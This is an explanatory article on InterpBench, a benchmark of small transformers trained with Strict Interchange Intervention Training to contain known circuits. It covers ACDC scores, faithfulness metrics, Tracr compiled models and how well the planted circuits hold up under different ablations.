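# Rohan Gupta and InterpBench: testing circuit discovery on networks whose circuits are known

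## Why is it hard to tell whether a discovered circuit is the right one?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network carries out by examining the network's internal parts. Much of it looks for circuits, the subsets of a network's components and connections that carry out a given task, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Researchers first found circuits in language models by hand, which was laborious, and then wrote programs to search for them, which is called circuit discovery. Nobody knows the right circuit in an ordinary network beforehand, so there is no known answer to check the program's result against. To address this, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a benchmark of 86 small networks trained to contain circuits fixed in advance.

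Rohan Gupta, the paper's first-named author, did this work as a fellow in the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS, which connects new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. His mentor, Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR AI, proposed the idea. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Gupta implemented the training method, Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), ran the evaluation experiments and set up the one model based on a circuit from a real language model. Iván Arcuschin set up the other tasks, did the statistics and wrote the first draft, and Thomas Kwa supplied the initial code for the older method that SIIT extends. The case for the benchmark is therefore the joint work of all four. Garriga-Alonso also co-wrote the 2023 paper on ACDC, the best-known discovery program, so some of the criticism below is of his own earlier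 work.

### Nodes, edges and ablations

The usual test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, does this. GPT-2 small is a transformer with 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between word positions, and one MLP layer, which transforms the information at each position separately. These heads and MLP layers are the network's nodes. Every node adds its output to a running total that later nodes take as input, so each node is connected to every later one. These connections are called edges, and GPT-2 small has roughly 32,000 of them.

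Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads out of 144. On their account, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice and output the one that remains. In the example, some heads detect at the second "John" that the name has already appeared. Others use that signal to steer the last group, the "name mover heads", away from "John", and this group copies "Mary" to the output.

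The evidence for an account like this comes from ablation. A researcher replaces a component's activation, the numbers it outputs on a given input, and checks whether the model's answer changes. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average activation over a set of sentences. An interchange intervention, also called resample ablation, uses the component's activation on a different input, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. Zeros remove everything the component carried, while the other two replacements keep whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next.

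Faithfulness is how well the network still does the task once the researcher has ablated everything outside the proposed circuit. Wang and colleagues measured it with the logit difference: the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". If F(M) is the average for the whole model and F(C) the average for the circuit alone, then

faithfulness = F(C) / F(M).

The whole model averaged 3.56. The circuit, with mean ablation outside it, fell 0.46 short, which gives 87%.

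### How ACDC searches, and how its authors scored it

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search for edges with a program called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The user supplies sentences that call for the task, corrupted versions that do not, and a threshold τ.

1. It takes the whole network G as its first candidate circuit H, and orders the nodes from the output back to the input.
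2. At each node it tries the incoming edges one at a time, replacing what passes along the edge with the value from the corrupted sentence.
3. It measures how far the candidate's predictions now lie from those of the whole network. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they diverge.
4. It deletes the edge for good if D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ, and otherwise puts it back.
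5. When it has been through every node, the surviving edges are the circuit.

ACDC returns a smaller circuit when its threshold, τ, is higher. On IOI, with τ at 0.0575, it returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had listed, but missed the heads that make the correct answer less likely. At a much lower threshold, ACDC included those heads as well as others that are not in the hand-made circuit. A comparison like this cannot show whether the extra heads are ACDC's mistakes or heads that the earlier researchers missed.

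Conmy and colleagues measured how well a method classified each edge as in the circuit or not, using published circuits as the reference. They varied the threshold and, at each setting, recorded the share of true edges the method found and the share of other edges it wrongly kept. Plotting one share against the other gives a ROC curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is 1 when a method ranks all true edges above all false ones, and 0.5 when it does no better than chance.

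Three of the five scored tasks used circuits that people had found by hand. These were IOI, "Greater-Than" (finishing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year), also in GPT-2 small, and "Docstring" (naming the next variable in Python documentation) in a four-layer model. The other two used tiny transformers made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. One reports what proportion of the symbols so far are x's, and the other reverses a list. The rival methods were Subnetwork Probing (SP), which learns a mask over nodes, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which ranks nodes by a gradient-based estimate of their importance. These are the edge-level AUROCs from the paper, under two kinds of ablation:

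| Task | ACDC, resample | SP, resample | HISP, resample | ACDC, zero | SP, zero | HISP, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| Tracr, proportion | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| Tracr, reverse | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

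With resample ablation, ACDC scored highest on all three language tasks. With zero ablation, it scored well below HISP on IOI, but its results on the two compiled models improved from poor to perfect. The metric used in the search also mattered. When Conmy and colleagues replaced KL divergence with each task's own metric, ACDC's score fell to 0.589 on IOI and to 0.461, worse than chance, on Greater-Than. They concluded that the method was competitive but not robust.

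### Answer keys made of hypotheses

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that the hand-found circuits they used as ground truth probably include some edges that do not belong and miss others that do, so these labels are not fully reliable.

The labels Conmy and colleagues used depended partly on judgment and guesses. Wang and colleagues had described the IOI circuit as groups of heads with arrows between the groups. To get edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every member of one group to every member of the next, which produced 1,041 edges. For Greater-Than, they compromised because under a literal reading of the published circuit, one kind of connection would have made up more than half of it. The Docstring edges were the ones the original researchers had guessed were most important but lacked the software to test.

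Conmy and colleagues tested the 37-edge Docstring circuit by running it alone. Its mean logit difference was −1.6, against 0.48 for the whole model, so on average it favoured wrong completions. ACDC's score of 0.982 on Docstring, its highest on any language task, therefore reflects close agreement with a circuit that does not do the task.

The IOI circuit holds up better, but its discoverers had already found problems with it. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They added eight of these "backup" heads to the circuit. They then applied a stricter test, completeness, which requires the circuit C and the whole model M to behave alike after the same set of nodes K is removed from both. The difference in their scores, |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|, should be small for every K. Random choices of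 K gave small differences, but a search for the worst cases found differences as large as 3.09, on a scale where the intact model scores 3.56. Wang and colleagues also tested a circuit with half the heads, and its faithfulness was comparable to that of the full one, so they could not have chosen between the two on faithfulness alone.

### Why faithfulness does not settle it

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that a circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on the experimenter's choices, so picking the most faithful circuit can't reliably replace checking against an answer key. They listed six choices that go into an ablation experiment, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what to replace them with and at which word positions. They found that seven published studies had used seven different combinations of these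 choices.

Miller and colleagues then re-scored the IOI circuit while varying these choices. The original choices give 87%. Others gave scores below 0%, where the circuit puts the wrong name ahead, or above 100%, where it puts the right name further ahead than the whole model does. The variant closest to what Wang and colleagues had hypothesised, with edges ablated at specified positions, had a median score well over 100%. Even when the choices were fixed, scores varied widely around the average, and a few sentences scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

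Miller and colleagues' most telling example comes from the compiled proportion model, where one edge carries only the positions of the symbols. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation leaves them intact and the edge looks dispensable, whereas zero ablation destroys them and the edge looks essential. Conmy and colleagues had taken methods that searched with resample ablation and scored them against the circuit that zero ablation requires. Once Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search and the reference circuit, and adapted SP and HISP to work on edges, all three methods recovered the circuits of both compiled models perfectly. A "true circuit" is therefore well defined only once the ablation is specified, even in a constructed network.

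Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) go further in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, stating that switching the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. They cite Miller and colleagues, whose paper documents large shifts in scores but no reversed ranking. The IOI row in the table above does support the claim, since ACDC beats HISP under resample ablation but loses to it under zero ablation. However, the scores in that row measure agreement with a hand-found circuit, not faithfulness.

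A natural model may also have no single correct circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on one simple copying task in five language models, changing only how common the words in the prompts were. The 75 circuits they obtained differed in structure, even between runs under the same condition. Yet the edges specific to one condition also helped under the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. If that holds more widely, an edge-by-edge comparison with one hand-found circuit will penalise a method for returning a different circuit that works equally well.

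### The argument from missing ground truth

The main evidence for most published circuits is that they pass some causal test, but there are several competing tests, and each can be used with several kinds of ablation. To choose among them, researchers need to know which ones accept true circuits and reject false ones, and this requires networks whose true circuits are known. The true circuits of the models they care about are not known. Circuits found by hand can't be used instead, because they were accepted for passing these same tests. Gupta and colleagues therefore concluded that networks with known circuits have to be constructed. Tracr already did this, but they considered its networks too unlike trained ones to be a fair test.

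The argument depends mostly on the step about hand-found circuits, which InterpBench supports with a measurement. The researchers took the version of GPT-2 small's IOI circuit that ACDC had been scored against and ran 10,000 sentences through the model. They applied resample ablation to each node and recorded the node effect, the share of cases in which the model's answer was no longer correct. Nodes inside the circuit had a mean effect of 0.028, and nodes outside it 0.009. But some nodes outside the circuit had more effect than some inside it.

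The authors left the first MLP layer out of these figures, although it had by far the largest effect of any node. Ablating it changed the answer almost every time, an effect of 0.999. They judged its status unclear because Wang and colleagues had not studied it and ACDC's answer key did not count it as part of the circuit. But the earlier papers do not settle whether it belongs to the circuit. An appendix by Wang and colleagues reports that removing the layer reverses the sign of the logit difference, although their circuit contains only attention heads. Conmy and colleagues say their version of the circuit includes the connections between MLP layers and the circuit's heads.

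These numbers are weaker evidence against the IOI circuit than they may look. A head can be part of a circuit and still have a small effect when ablated alone if backup heads take over, and Gupta and colleagues themselves mention redundancy as a possible explanation. The measure also counts only changed answers, so it misses cases where the logit difference shrinks a good deal but "John" does not overtake "Mary". Even a node with no effect would probably score above zero, because the paper's formula counts every wrong answer, including errors the model would have made anyway. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in about 0.7% of their sentences, so the median outside node, at 0.8%, may have next to no effect of its own. The model needs the first MLP layer for nearly everything, including IOI, so whether that layer belongs to the IOI circuit is partly a question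 of definition. The measurement doesn't settle whether Wang and colleagues were wrong about how GPT-2 small picks out "Mary", but it supports the narrower point that the field's most-studied circuit does not separate nodes cleanly enough to serve as ground truth.

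## Why were compiled models not enough, and how is a known circuit trained into a network?

### How Tracr turns a program into a transformer

Tracr, which produced the two constructed models in the ACDC tests, compiles programs written in a small language called RASP. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav designed RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) so that each instruction corresponds to something a transformer can do. Some instructions act on each position separately, like an MLP layer. Others move information between positions, like an attention head. The program selects which positions each position should draw from, then averages some value over the selected ones.

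Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, explain their compiler with the program from those tests that reports the proportion of x's so far. This is what its three lines do on the input "xacx":

| Line of the program | Result | Part of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| `is_x = (tokens == "x")` | 1, 0, 0, 1 | first MLP layer |
| `prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)` | each position selects itself and all earlier ones | attention pattern of a head in the second attention layer |
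| `frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 | output of the same head |

To compile the program, Tracr first turns it into a graph with one node per operation and works out which values each operation could produce. It then translates each operation using a library of hand-designed parts. A position-by-position operation becomes an MLP layer, often one that works as a lookup table, and a select-and-average operation becomes an attention head. Tracr places each part in a later layer than the parts it depends on, then writes out the weights.

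The parts pass information through the network's running total, called the residual stream. Tracr reserves separate dimensions of the stream for each variable throughout the network. In the x-counting model, the stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input symbols, their positions and a constant, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The model has four layers, alternating between attention and MLP, and the first and last do nothing. Because every dimension has a label, anyone can identify the true circuit from the program.

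### What is wrong with testing on compiled models

Gupta and colleagues accepted that Tracr's circuits are correct but doubted that its networks resemble trained ones. Most of the weights and activations in a compiled network are zero, and the task uses only a small part of the network. There is also no superposition, which occurs when a network has more features (the variables it represents internally) than dimensions, so that features share dimensions. Settings that work on compiled models may not suit a trained network, so researchers can't use compiled models to tune a discovery method. On the x-counting model, for instance, a method could come close to the correct circuit just by discarding components that output nothing.

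Lindner and colleagues, who created Tracr, called success on compiled models a minimum bar and warned that a tool might exploit their tidy layout. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, a collection of 121 compiled programs, considered such models fit for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. They reasoned that a method that works on trained transformers should also work on the simpler compiled ones, but a method that works on compiled models may not work on trained ones. The first claim is uncertain because, as Lindner and colleagues pointed out, a method might depend on properties that only real models have. Such a method could fail on a compiled model and still be useful.

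Lindner and colleagues also tried to make their models more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all the other weights frozen. The x-counting model worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. It dropped the dimensions for symbols other than x, which the task doesn't need, and stored the positions in overlapping directions, so it had some superposition.

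Compressing a compiled model does not solve the problem. Gupta and colleagues point out that compression leaves the model's structure unchanged, so components that were entirely zero remain so. Compression can also change how the model represents information. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a program that sorts numbers, the model kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean they pointed the same way). The original model used a separate dimension for each position a number might move to, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single quantity. Lindner and colleagues acknowledged that the compiler's labels were then no longer an exact ground truth.

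### Interchange Intervention Training

Gupta and colleagues instead trained a network with random initial weights to contain the compiled model's circuit. They built on Interchange Intervention Training (IIT), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) developed in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. The original aim of IIT was to produce networks that generalise better and are easier to interpret because their internal steps follow an algorithm people already understand.

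Training on inputs and outputs alone does not ensure this, as a tiny network from their paper shows. The network computes whether both of its inputs are true. It has two hidden neurons, one supposed to carry the first input and the other the second. It answers correctly on all four possible inputs. But suppose it runs on (true, false) and the second neuron receives the value it would have on (false, true). Both neurons should now stand for "true", so the network should output "true". It outputs "false" because each neuron mixes in a little of the other input, and the total falls just short of the threshold. Over all such swaps, the network agrees with the algorithm 81.25% of the time. After one IIT update, it agrees every time.

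IIT requires an algorithm H, a network N and an alignment Π, which assigns each step V of the algorithm to certain nodes of the network. Each training example uses two inputs, a base b and a source s. IntInv(N, b, s, V) stands for the output of N on the base after an interchange intervention that gives V its value on the source. The same intervention works on the algorithm. The loss is

L_IIT = Loss( IntInv(H, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) ),

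where Loss is an ordinary measure of the distance between two outputs. The loss is small when replacing the value of a step in the algorithm, and of its aligned nodes in the network, leads to the same answer.

### The nodes that IIT leaves alone

Gupta noticed that IIT never intervenes on non-aligned nodes. These nodes should not affect the output, but the loss does not penalise the network if they do. The paper illustrates this with a network that computes 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit. In this version, with made-up node functions and numbers, node A (the aligned one) computes 3x + 2, node B computes x, node C computes −x, and the output is their sum. The base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 4.

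| Nodes given their source values | A | B | C | Output | Output if only A mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 1 | −4 | 2 | 5 |
| B and C | 5 | 4 | −4 | 5 | 5 |

The network is always right on ordinary inputs, because B and C cancel out. Replacing A gives 14, as in the algorithm, and the same holds for any other base and source, so the IIT loss is zero. Yet replacing B alone changes the answer from 5 to 8. This would be a serious fault in a benchmark, because a discovery method that correctly reported B as part of the network's circuit would be marked wrong under the answer key. The last row shows that a faithfulness test would also miss the problem if all the replacement values came from the same source, because B and C would still cancel out.

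Gupta recalls on his website complaining to Garriga-Alonso that IIT models would be "leaky", and that Garriga-Alonso thought he was insane. After all, Geiger and colleagues had published a proof that a network with zero IIT loss faithfully follows the algorithm. Gupta answers that the proof holds for the interventions they considered, but that those interventions leave out the non-aligned nodes.

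The IIT paper supports his point. Geiger and colleagues correctly prove that if the loss is zero, then for every base and source, intervening on the aligned nodes has the same effect as intervening on the matching step of the algorithm. But they also write that this makes the algorithm a "constructive" abstraction of the network, and the definition of that term, from Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), requires more. It divides the network's variables into groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, and it belongs to a stricter family of definitions that take all potential interventions into account, not just a chosen set.

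The definition does allow a network to have parts that correspond to nothing in the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), which restates the definition for neural networks, explicitly allows a group of such neurons. But changing one of them corresponds to changing nothing in the algorithm, so the network's answer has to stay the same. Zero IIT loss doesn't guarantee that, as node B shows. Gupta's page gives a similar formal counterexample, which he had the AI model Claude write out.

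### Strict IIT

The remedy was to train the non-aligned nodes to have no effect. Strict IIT (SIIT) adds a second loss, which compares the network's output with the correct answer y for the base after an intervention on a non-aligned node U. A third loss, which Geiger and colleagues had also used, keeps the network accurate when nobody intervenes:

L_strict = Loss( y, IntInv(N, b, s, U) )

L_behaviour = Loss( y, N(b) )

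In the example above, L_strict would be positive whenever U was B or C and the base and source differed, so training would push both nodes towards a constant output.

1. Take a base and a source from the training data.
2. Pick a step of the algorithm at random, intervene on it and on its aligned nodes, and update the network's weights to reduce L_IIT.
3. Pick a non-aligned node at random, intervene on it, and update the weights to reduce L_strict.
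4. Run the network on the base without any intervention, and update the weights to reduce L_behaviour.
5. Repeat with new pairs until the network passes the tests described below or the training budget runs out.

Gupta and his co-authors also tried freezing the weights outside the circuit and blocking the training signal from reaching them, but neither worked as well. He suspects this was because their networks were small and started from random weights. A frozen random node keeps adding noise to the few dimensions the circuit needs, whereas SIIT drastically shrinks the outputs of some of these nodes.

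SIIT does not fully meet Beckers and Halpern's definition, which covers any value a non-aligned node could be given. SIIT only gives the node values that it takes on other inputs from the same task. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such a node can still add a constant to the output and may behave differently on inputs unlike those in training. Setting the node to zero reveals any constant contribution, which matters for judging how real the circuits are.

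### The recipe

For all but one of the models, the compiled Tracr transformer serves as the algorithm H. It supplies the correct answers on ordinary inputs and under interventions, but none of its weights go into the new network. Gupta and colleagues gave the new network up to four attention heads per layer, where Tracr usually uses one or two, so that some heads would lie outside the circuit. They also halved the size of each head. The residual stream is as wide as all the heads in a layer combined, so the network must fit its variables into a space that Tracr did not lay out for them.

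The alignment maps each MLP layer in the compiled model to the MLP in the same layer of the new network, and each head to a randomly chosen head in that layer. Its nodes are whole heads and whole MLPs, so it does not specify how a head works internally.

Gupta and colleagues trained each network on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs, usually for one to eight hours on a single graphics card, until it scored 100% on two tests with separate validation data. The first, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of interventions on aligned nodes after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The second, strict interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of interventions on non-aligned nodes that leave the network's output unchanged.

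They had to choose the weight of the strictness loss separately for each task. L_IIT and L_behaviour always had a weight of 1, while the weight of L_strict ranged from 0.4 for most tasks to 10 for the x-counting one. In a trial on four tasks, 0.5 gave the best results on average. The non-aligned nodes had more influence at lower weights, and the aligned nodes followed the algorithm less well at higher ones. Results also depended on the random starting point, much more for some tasks than for others.

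The remaining model performs indirect object identification. Its algorithm is a three-step simplification of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had proposed for GPT-2 small, rather than a RASP program. In the sentence about Mary and John, the first step finds the position where the repeated name, "John", first occurred. The second copies the name from that position. The third raises the scores of all other names, so "Mary" scores higher than "John". The simplified version omits the backup heads that complicated the original circuit.

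The network for this task has six layers of four heads each and is far smaller than GPT-2 small. Gupta and colleagues aligned each step with an entire layer, so the known circuit is coarser than in the Tracr tasks, where individual heads have assigned roles. They applied L_IIT and L_strict only at the last word, where the name has to appear, and trained the network on ordinary next-word prediction everywhere else. The model shows that SIIT also works with a circuit that nobody has written in RASP, but it is not evidence about how GPT-2 small does the task.

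### From 17 models to 86

The first release of InterpBench had 17 models: this one and 16 based on RASP programs that the team had GPT-4 write. The current version adds 10 models based on further programs generated the same way and 59 from TracrBench, for a total of 86. When Thurnherr and Scheurer asked GPT-4 for all 121 TracrBench programs, only 49 were correct, and they wrote the rest by hand.

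The larger number of tasks adds less variety than it might seem to. More than half of the 59 TracrBench tasks apply one function to each number in a list separately, such as doubling it, taking its cosine or checking whether it is prime. Tracr can compile such a task into a single MLP layer that works as a lookup table, which leaves little for a discovery method to find. Other tasks require information to move between positions, such as replacing each number with a count of the larger numbers in the list.

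The 69 newer models also come from a revised training method. Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, had set out to train several circuits into one network and changed SIIT along the way. The original loop updates the weights three times for each batch of data, once per loss, so the network is always chasing three different targets in turn. Gupta and colleagues had found that a single update on the sum of the losses worked worse, and Anders got the same result with the standard settings of Adam, the program that adjusts the weights. Adam scales each update using a running average of past ones. When Anders shortened the memory of that average, by lowering a setting called β₂ from 0.999 to 0.9, the single update worked:

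L = L_IIT + L_strict + L_behaviour

The other main change is to L_strict. Intervening on one non-aligned node at a time leaves the others intact, so they could learn to back each other up. Anders and Garriga-Alonso imagine two spare heads that do the same job as the circuit's own head, and a later MLP that compares all three and ignores whichever one differs from the other two. Their version therefore intervenes on each non-aligned node with a probability of 50%, so the network sometimes has to work without any of them.

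They present this backup behaviour as speculation, and their example isn't quite right. An MLP that ignored the odd one out would also ignore the circuit's own head when IIT intervened on it, and L_IIT would penalise that. But the general worry is sound, because the original L_strict never tests what happens when several non-aligned nodes change together. The new version still catches simpler leaks like the one in the 3x + 2 example, because it replaces exactly one of B and C half the time.

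Gupta and colleagues used both changes for the 69 newer models, along with a learning rate that falls during training. They trained the original 17 with the older loop. Many of the newer models fall slightly short of the 100% standard. For example, the model that counts how often each symbol occurs has a strict accuracy of 99.62%, so interventions on its non-aligned nodes still change the output about once in 265 tries.

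## Are the planted circuits real, and are the models realistic?

The benchmark works only if each network uses the circuit planted in it and resembles ordinary trained networks closely enough for the scores to carry over to them. Gupta and colleagues tested both conditions on their original models, the 16 based on RASP programs and the one for IOI. Other teams have since examined the larger set of 86.

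### One node at a time

The main measure is the node effect, the share of interchange interventions on a node that leave the network with a wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues also applied it to GPT-2 small. Two of the tasks, including the x-counting one, have numerical outputs, which count as changed only if they move by at least 0.05.

In the SIIT models, nodes outside the circuit had almost no effect. The largest effect was 0.09, for a node in the x-counting model. A node in the model that picks out unique symbols had an effect of 0.04, and no other model had an outside node above 0.01. Nodes inside the circuit usually had large effects, and in 11 of the 16 program-based models all of them had an effect of 1.00. The gap was just as clear in the IOI model, where effects were between 0.48 and 1.00 for inside nodes and 0.001 or less for outside nodes.

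Gupta and colleagues also trained networks with the strictness loss switched off, which amounts to ordinary IIT. In those networks, nodes outside the planted circuit often had a large effect. A finer measure, which records how far an intervention shifts the network's probabilities away from the right answer, gave the same result. On its scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the network does as badly as if it had run on the source input. SIIT models showed a clear gap between nodes inside and outside the circuit, and most IIT models did not. The flaw Gupta had noticed in the theory of IIT therefore also occurred in trained networks.

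This is a fairly easy test for the SIIT models, since it repeats the intervention they were trained to withstand. The original models had all passed a strict accuracy test at 100%, so it is more surprising that any node outside the circuit reached 0.09. Anders and Garriga-Alonso mention that the original code checked interchange accuracy on only one node per validation batch. If it checked strict accuracy the same way, it could have missed an outside node with a small effect.

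One of the ground-truth circuits also seems to include a node that does nothing. In the model that copies its input unchanged, the figures are consistent with a circuit of two nodes, with effects of 1 and 0. The network matches the compiled program under intervention, so the corresponding step of the program must have no effect either. A discovery method that sensibly left this node out would get a lower score.

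Mean ablation gave nearly the same results, with no outside node above 0.09. This adds limited evidence, because a node that passes the first test will usually pass the second. If a node's output hardly varies between inputs, its average is close to its value on any particular input.

### Zeros, and every outside node at once

The results are much less tidy when the replacement value is zero, or when all the outside nodes are ablated at once. The table covers six of the 16 models. The first three columns show the largest effect of any single outside node, and the last two show accuracy with every outside node ablated.

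| Task (case number) | Interchange | Mean | Zero | Accuracy, all at mean | Accuracy, all at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's so far (3) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.428 | 0.0 | 0.131 |
| Open minus close tokens (4) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.248 |
| Copy the input (8) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.632 | 0.634 |
| Rare, common or frequent (18) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.112 | 0.949 | 0.913 |
| Unique symbols (21) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.107 | 0.889 | 0.544 |
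| Sentiment of emojis (36) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Case 4 is the worst under zero ablation. Its median outside node has an effect of 0.750, so zeroing a typical component that supposedly plays no part in the task changes three answers out of four. In the spam-detection model, the expected order is reversed. Zeroing the circuit's own nodes never changed the answer, while zeroing one outside node changed it 10% of the time. In half of the 16 models, no outside node had any effect under zero ablation.

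Gupta and colleagues concede that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but point out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 paper on the circuits of language models, gives the usual reason, that zero is an arbitrary value and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a network. SIIT makes this problem likely because it allows a node outside the circuit to add a constant. Suppose such a node always adds 0.3 to the output and the rest of the network has adjusted to that. Replacing the node's value with its value on another input, or with its average, changes nothing, but setting it to zero shifts every answer by 0.3. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside nodes with a large zero effect had small outputs that hardly varied. They left a few exceptions unexplained, such as the last MLP layer in a model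 that counts words by length.

Constant outside nodes can't explain the results for joint mean ablation, though, because replacing them all with their averages would leave the network unchanged. Accuracy fell to 0.0 in case 3 and 0.525 in case 4. The 14 classification tasks did better, with 11 staying above 0.8, but the copying model got more than a third of its answers wrong even though none of its outside nodes had an effect above 0.01 alone. The original strictness loss replaced one outside node at a time, so training didn't prevent small individual effects from adding up.

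Gupta and colleagues reply that ablating many nodes at once puts a network into states it never reaches in normal use, and that the same would happen in realistic models. There is evidence for this from ordinary language models. When Bayat Makou and colleagues zeroed the 71–95% of edges outside their circuits, accuracy dropped below 0.4% in the larger models, and with mean ablation the circuits kept between 14% and 68%. But a planted circuit is supposed to be cleaner than a discovered one. Gupta and colleagues argue that hand-found circuits such as IOI are not guaranteed to be real because they are not completely faithful, yet most of their planted circuits aren't completely faithful under joint mean ablation either.

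For the two tasks with numerical outputs, they add that the 0.05 tolerance is strict. When they relaxed it for case 3, accuracy rose to 28.9% at a tolerance of 0.1, 84.1% at 0.25 and 98.9% at 0.5. This helps only a little, because the correct outputs are fractions between 0 and 1, so a network that always answered 1/2 would score 100% at a tolerance of 0.5. At 0.25, an answer of 1/2 still passes when the correct answer is 1/3. The circuit running alone roughly tracks how many x's there have been, but it does not compute the fraction.

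The newer models may be better in this respect, because their strictness loss replaces many outside nodes at once. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten of them with everything outside the known circuit set to its value on another input. The circuits gave the same answer as the full network 97.33% to 100% of the time. These figures come from resample ablation, so they are not directly comparable with the mean-ablation figures in the table, but they suggest that the revised training did what Anders and Garriga-Alonso wanted.

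### What the circuit is known relative to

Geng and colleagues also measured how much the choice of ablation matters on these networks. They made altered versions of each known circuit by swapping some of its components for outside ones, keeping the size the same. They then compared each altered version with the original to check whether the more faithful circuit also better reproduced the network's answers on new inputs. In the task that swaps neighbouring items in a list, the circuit rated more faithful under resample ablation was the worse one in 1.1% of pairs. Under zero ablation, this happened in 71.7% of pairs, and the circuit rated more faithful agreed with the full network 61 percentage points less often on average.

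Their measure of "better" also uses resample ablation, so this doesn't prove that resampling is right and zeroing wrong. It does show that the circuit is known only relative to interchange interventions on whole nodes, with replacement values taken from other inputs to the same task. A researcher who searches with zero ablation is asking a different question, which has a different answer in some of these networks. Miller and colleagues had found the same for compiled models.

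The word "whole" also matters because ACDC and most later methods search for edges, while SIIT trains nodes. Training nodes still partly determines which edges matter. If replacing a node outside the circuit never changes the answer, the answer doesn't depend on that node's edges, at least for values the node normally takes. Training also tends to penalize shortcuts between nodes in the circuit. Suppose the program goes from step 1 to step 2 to step 3, but in the network the node for step 3 also reads step 1 directly. When IIT gives step 2 its value from another input, step 1 keeps its old value, so the shortcut leads to an answer the program would not give, and the loss goes up.

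However, SIIT never replaces what passes along a single edge. Doing that gives the receiving node one input from the source and the rest from the base. This mixture may not occur on any real input, and training does not determine how the node responds to it. Geng and colleagues ran into a related problem. Keeping only the edges in the answer key could lose contributions that keeping whole nodes preserves, so they had to include every outgoing edge of each circuit node. A method that reports one of those extra edges may describe the network correctly and still be penalized.

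Similarly, SIIT constrains each attention head only as a whole, while discovery methods usually treat its query, key and value inputs as separate nodes. Queries and keys determine where the head looks, and values determine what it copies. Gupta and colleagues therefore count a head as found if a method finds any of these parts. *MIB* (2025), a later interpretability benchmark that Gupta and Arcuschin co-wrote, includes an IOI model inspired by InterpBench and scores methods on its edges, on the grounds that the true edges are known. For models trained with SIIT, that claim is stronger than the training supports.

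### How realistic are the networks?

Gupta and colleagues used two measures to compare SIIT networks with natural ones, meaning small transformers trained in the ordinary way on the same toy tasks. The first, used only for the x-counting task, is the KL divergence between histograms of the networks' weights. For the second, they ran ACDC on each network at a range of thresholds, mean-ablated the nodes it rejected and recorded the accuracy at each threshold. They then correlated the SIIT network's accuracy curve with the natural network's, and averaged the correlations over five tasks.

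| Compared with natural models | Tracr | SIIT | IIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence between weight histograms (lower is closer) | 6.87 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Correlation of accuracy under ACDC (higher is closer) | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

SIIT networks are much closer to natural ones than compiled networks are. Plain IIT scores slightly better than SIIT on both measures, as one might expect if the strictness loss makes the network less natural, but the authors consider the differences too small to support any substantial claim.

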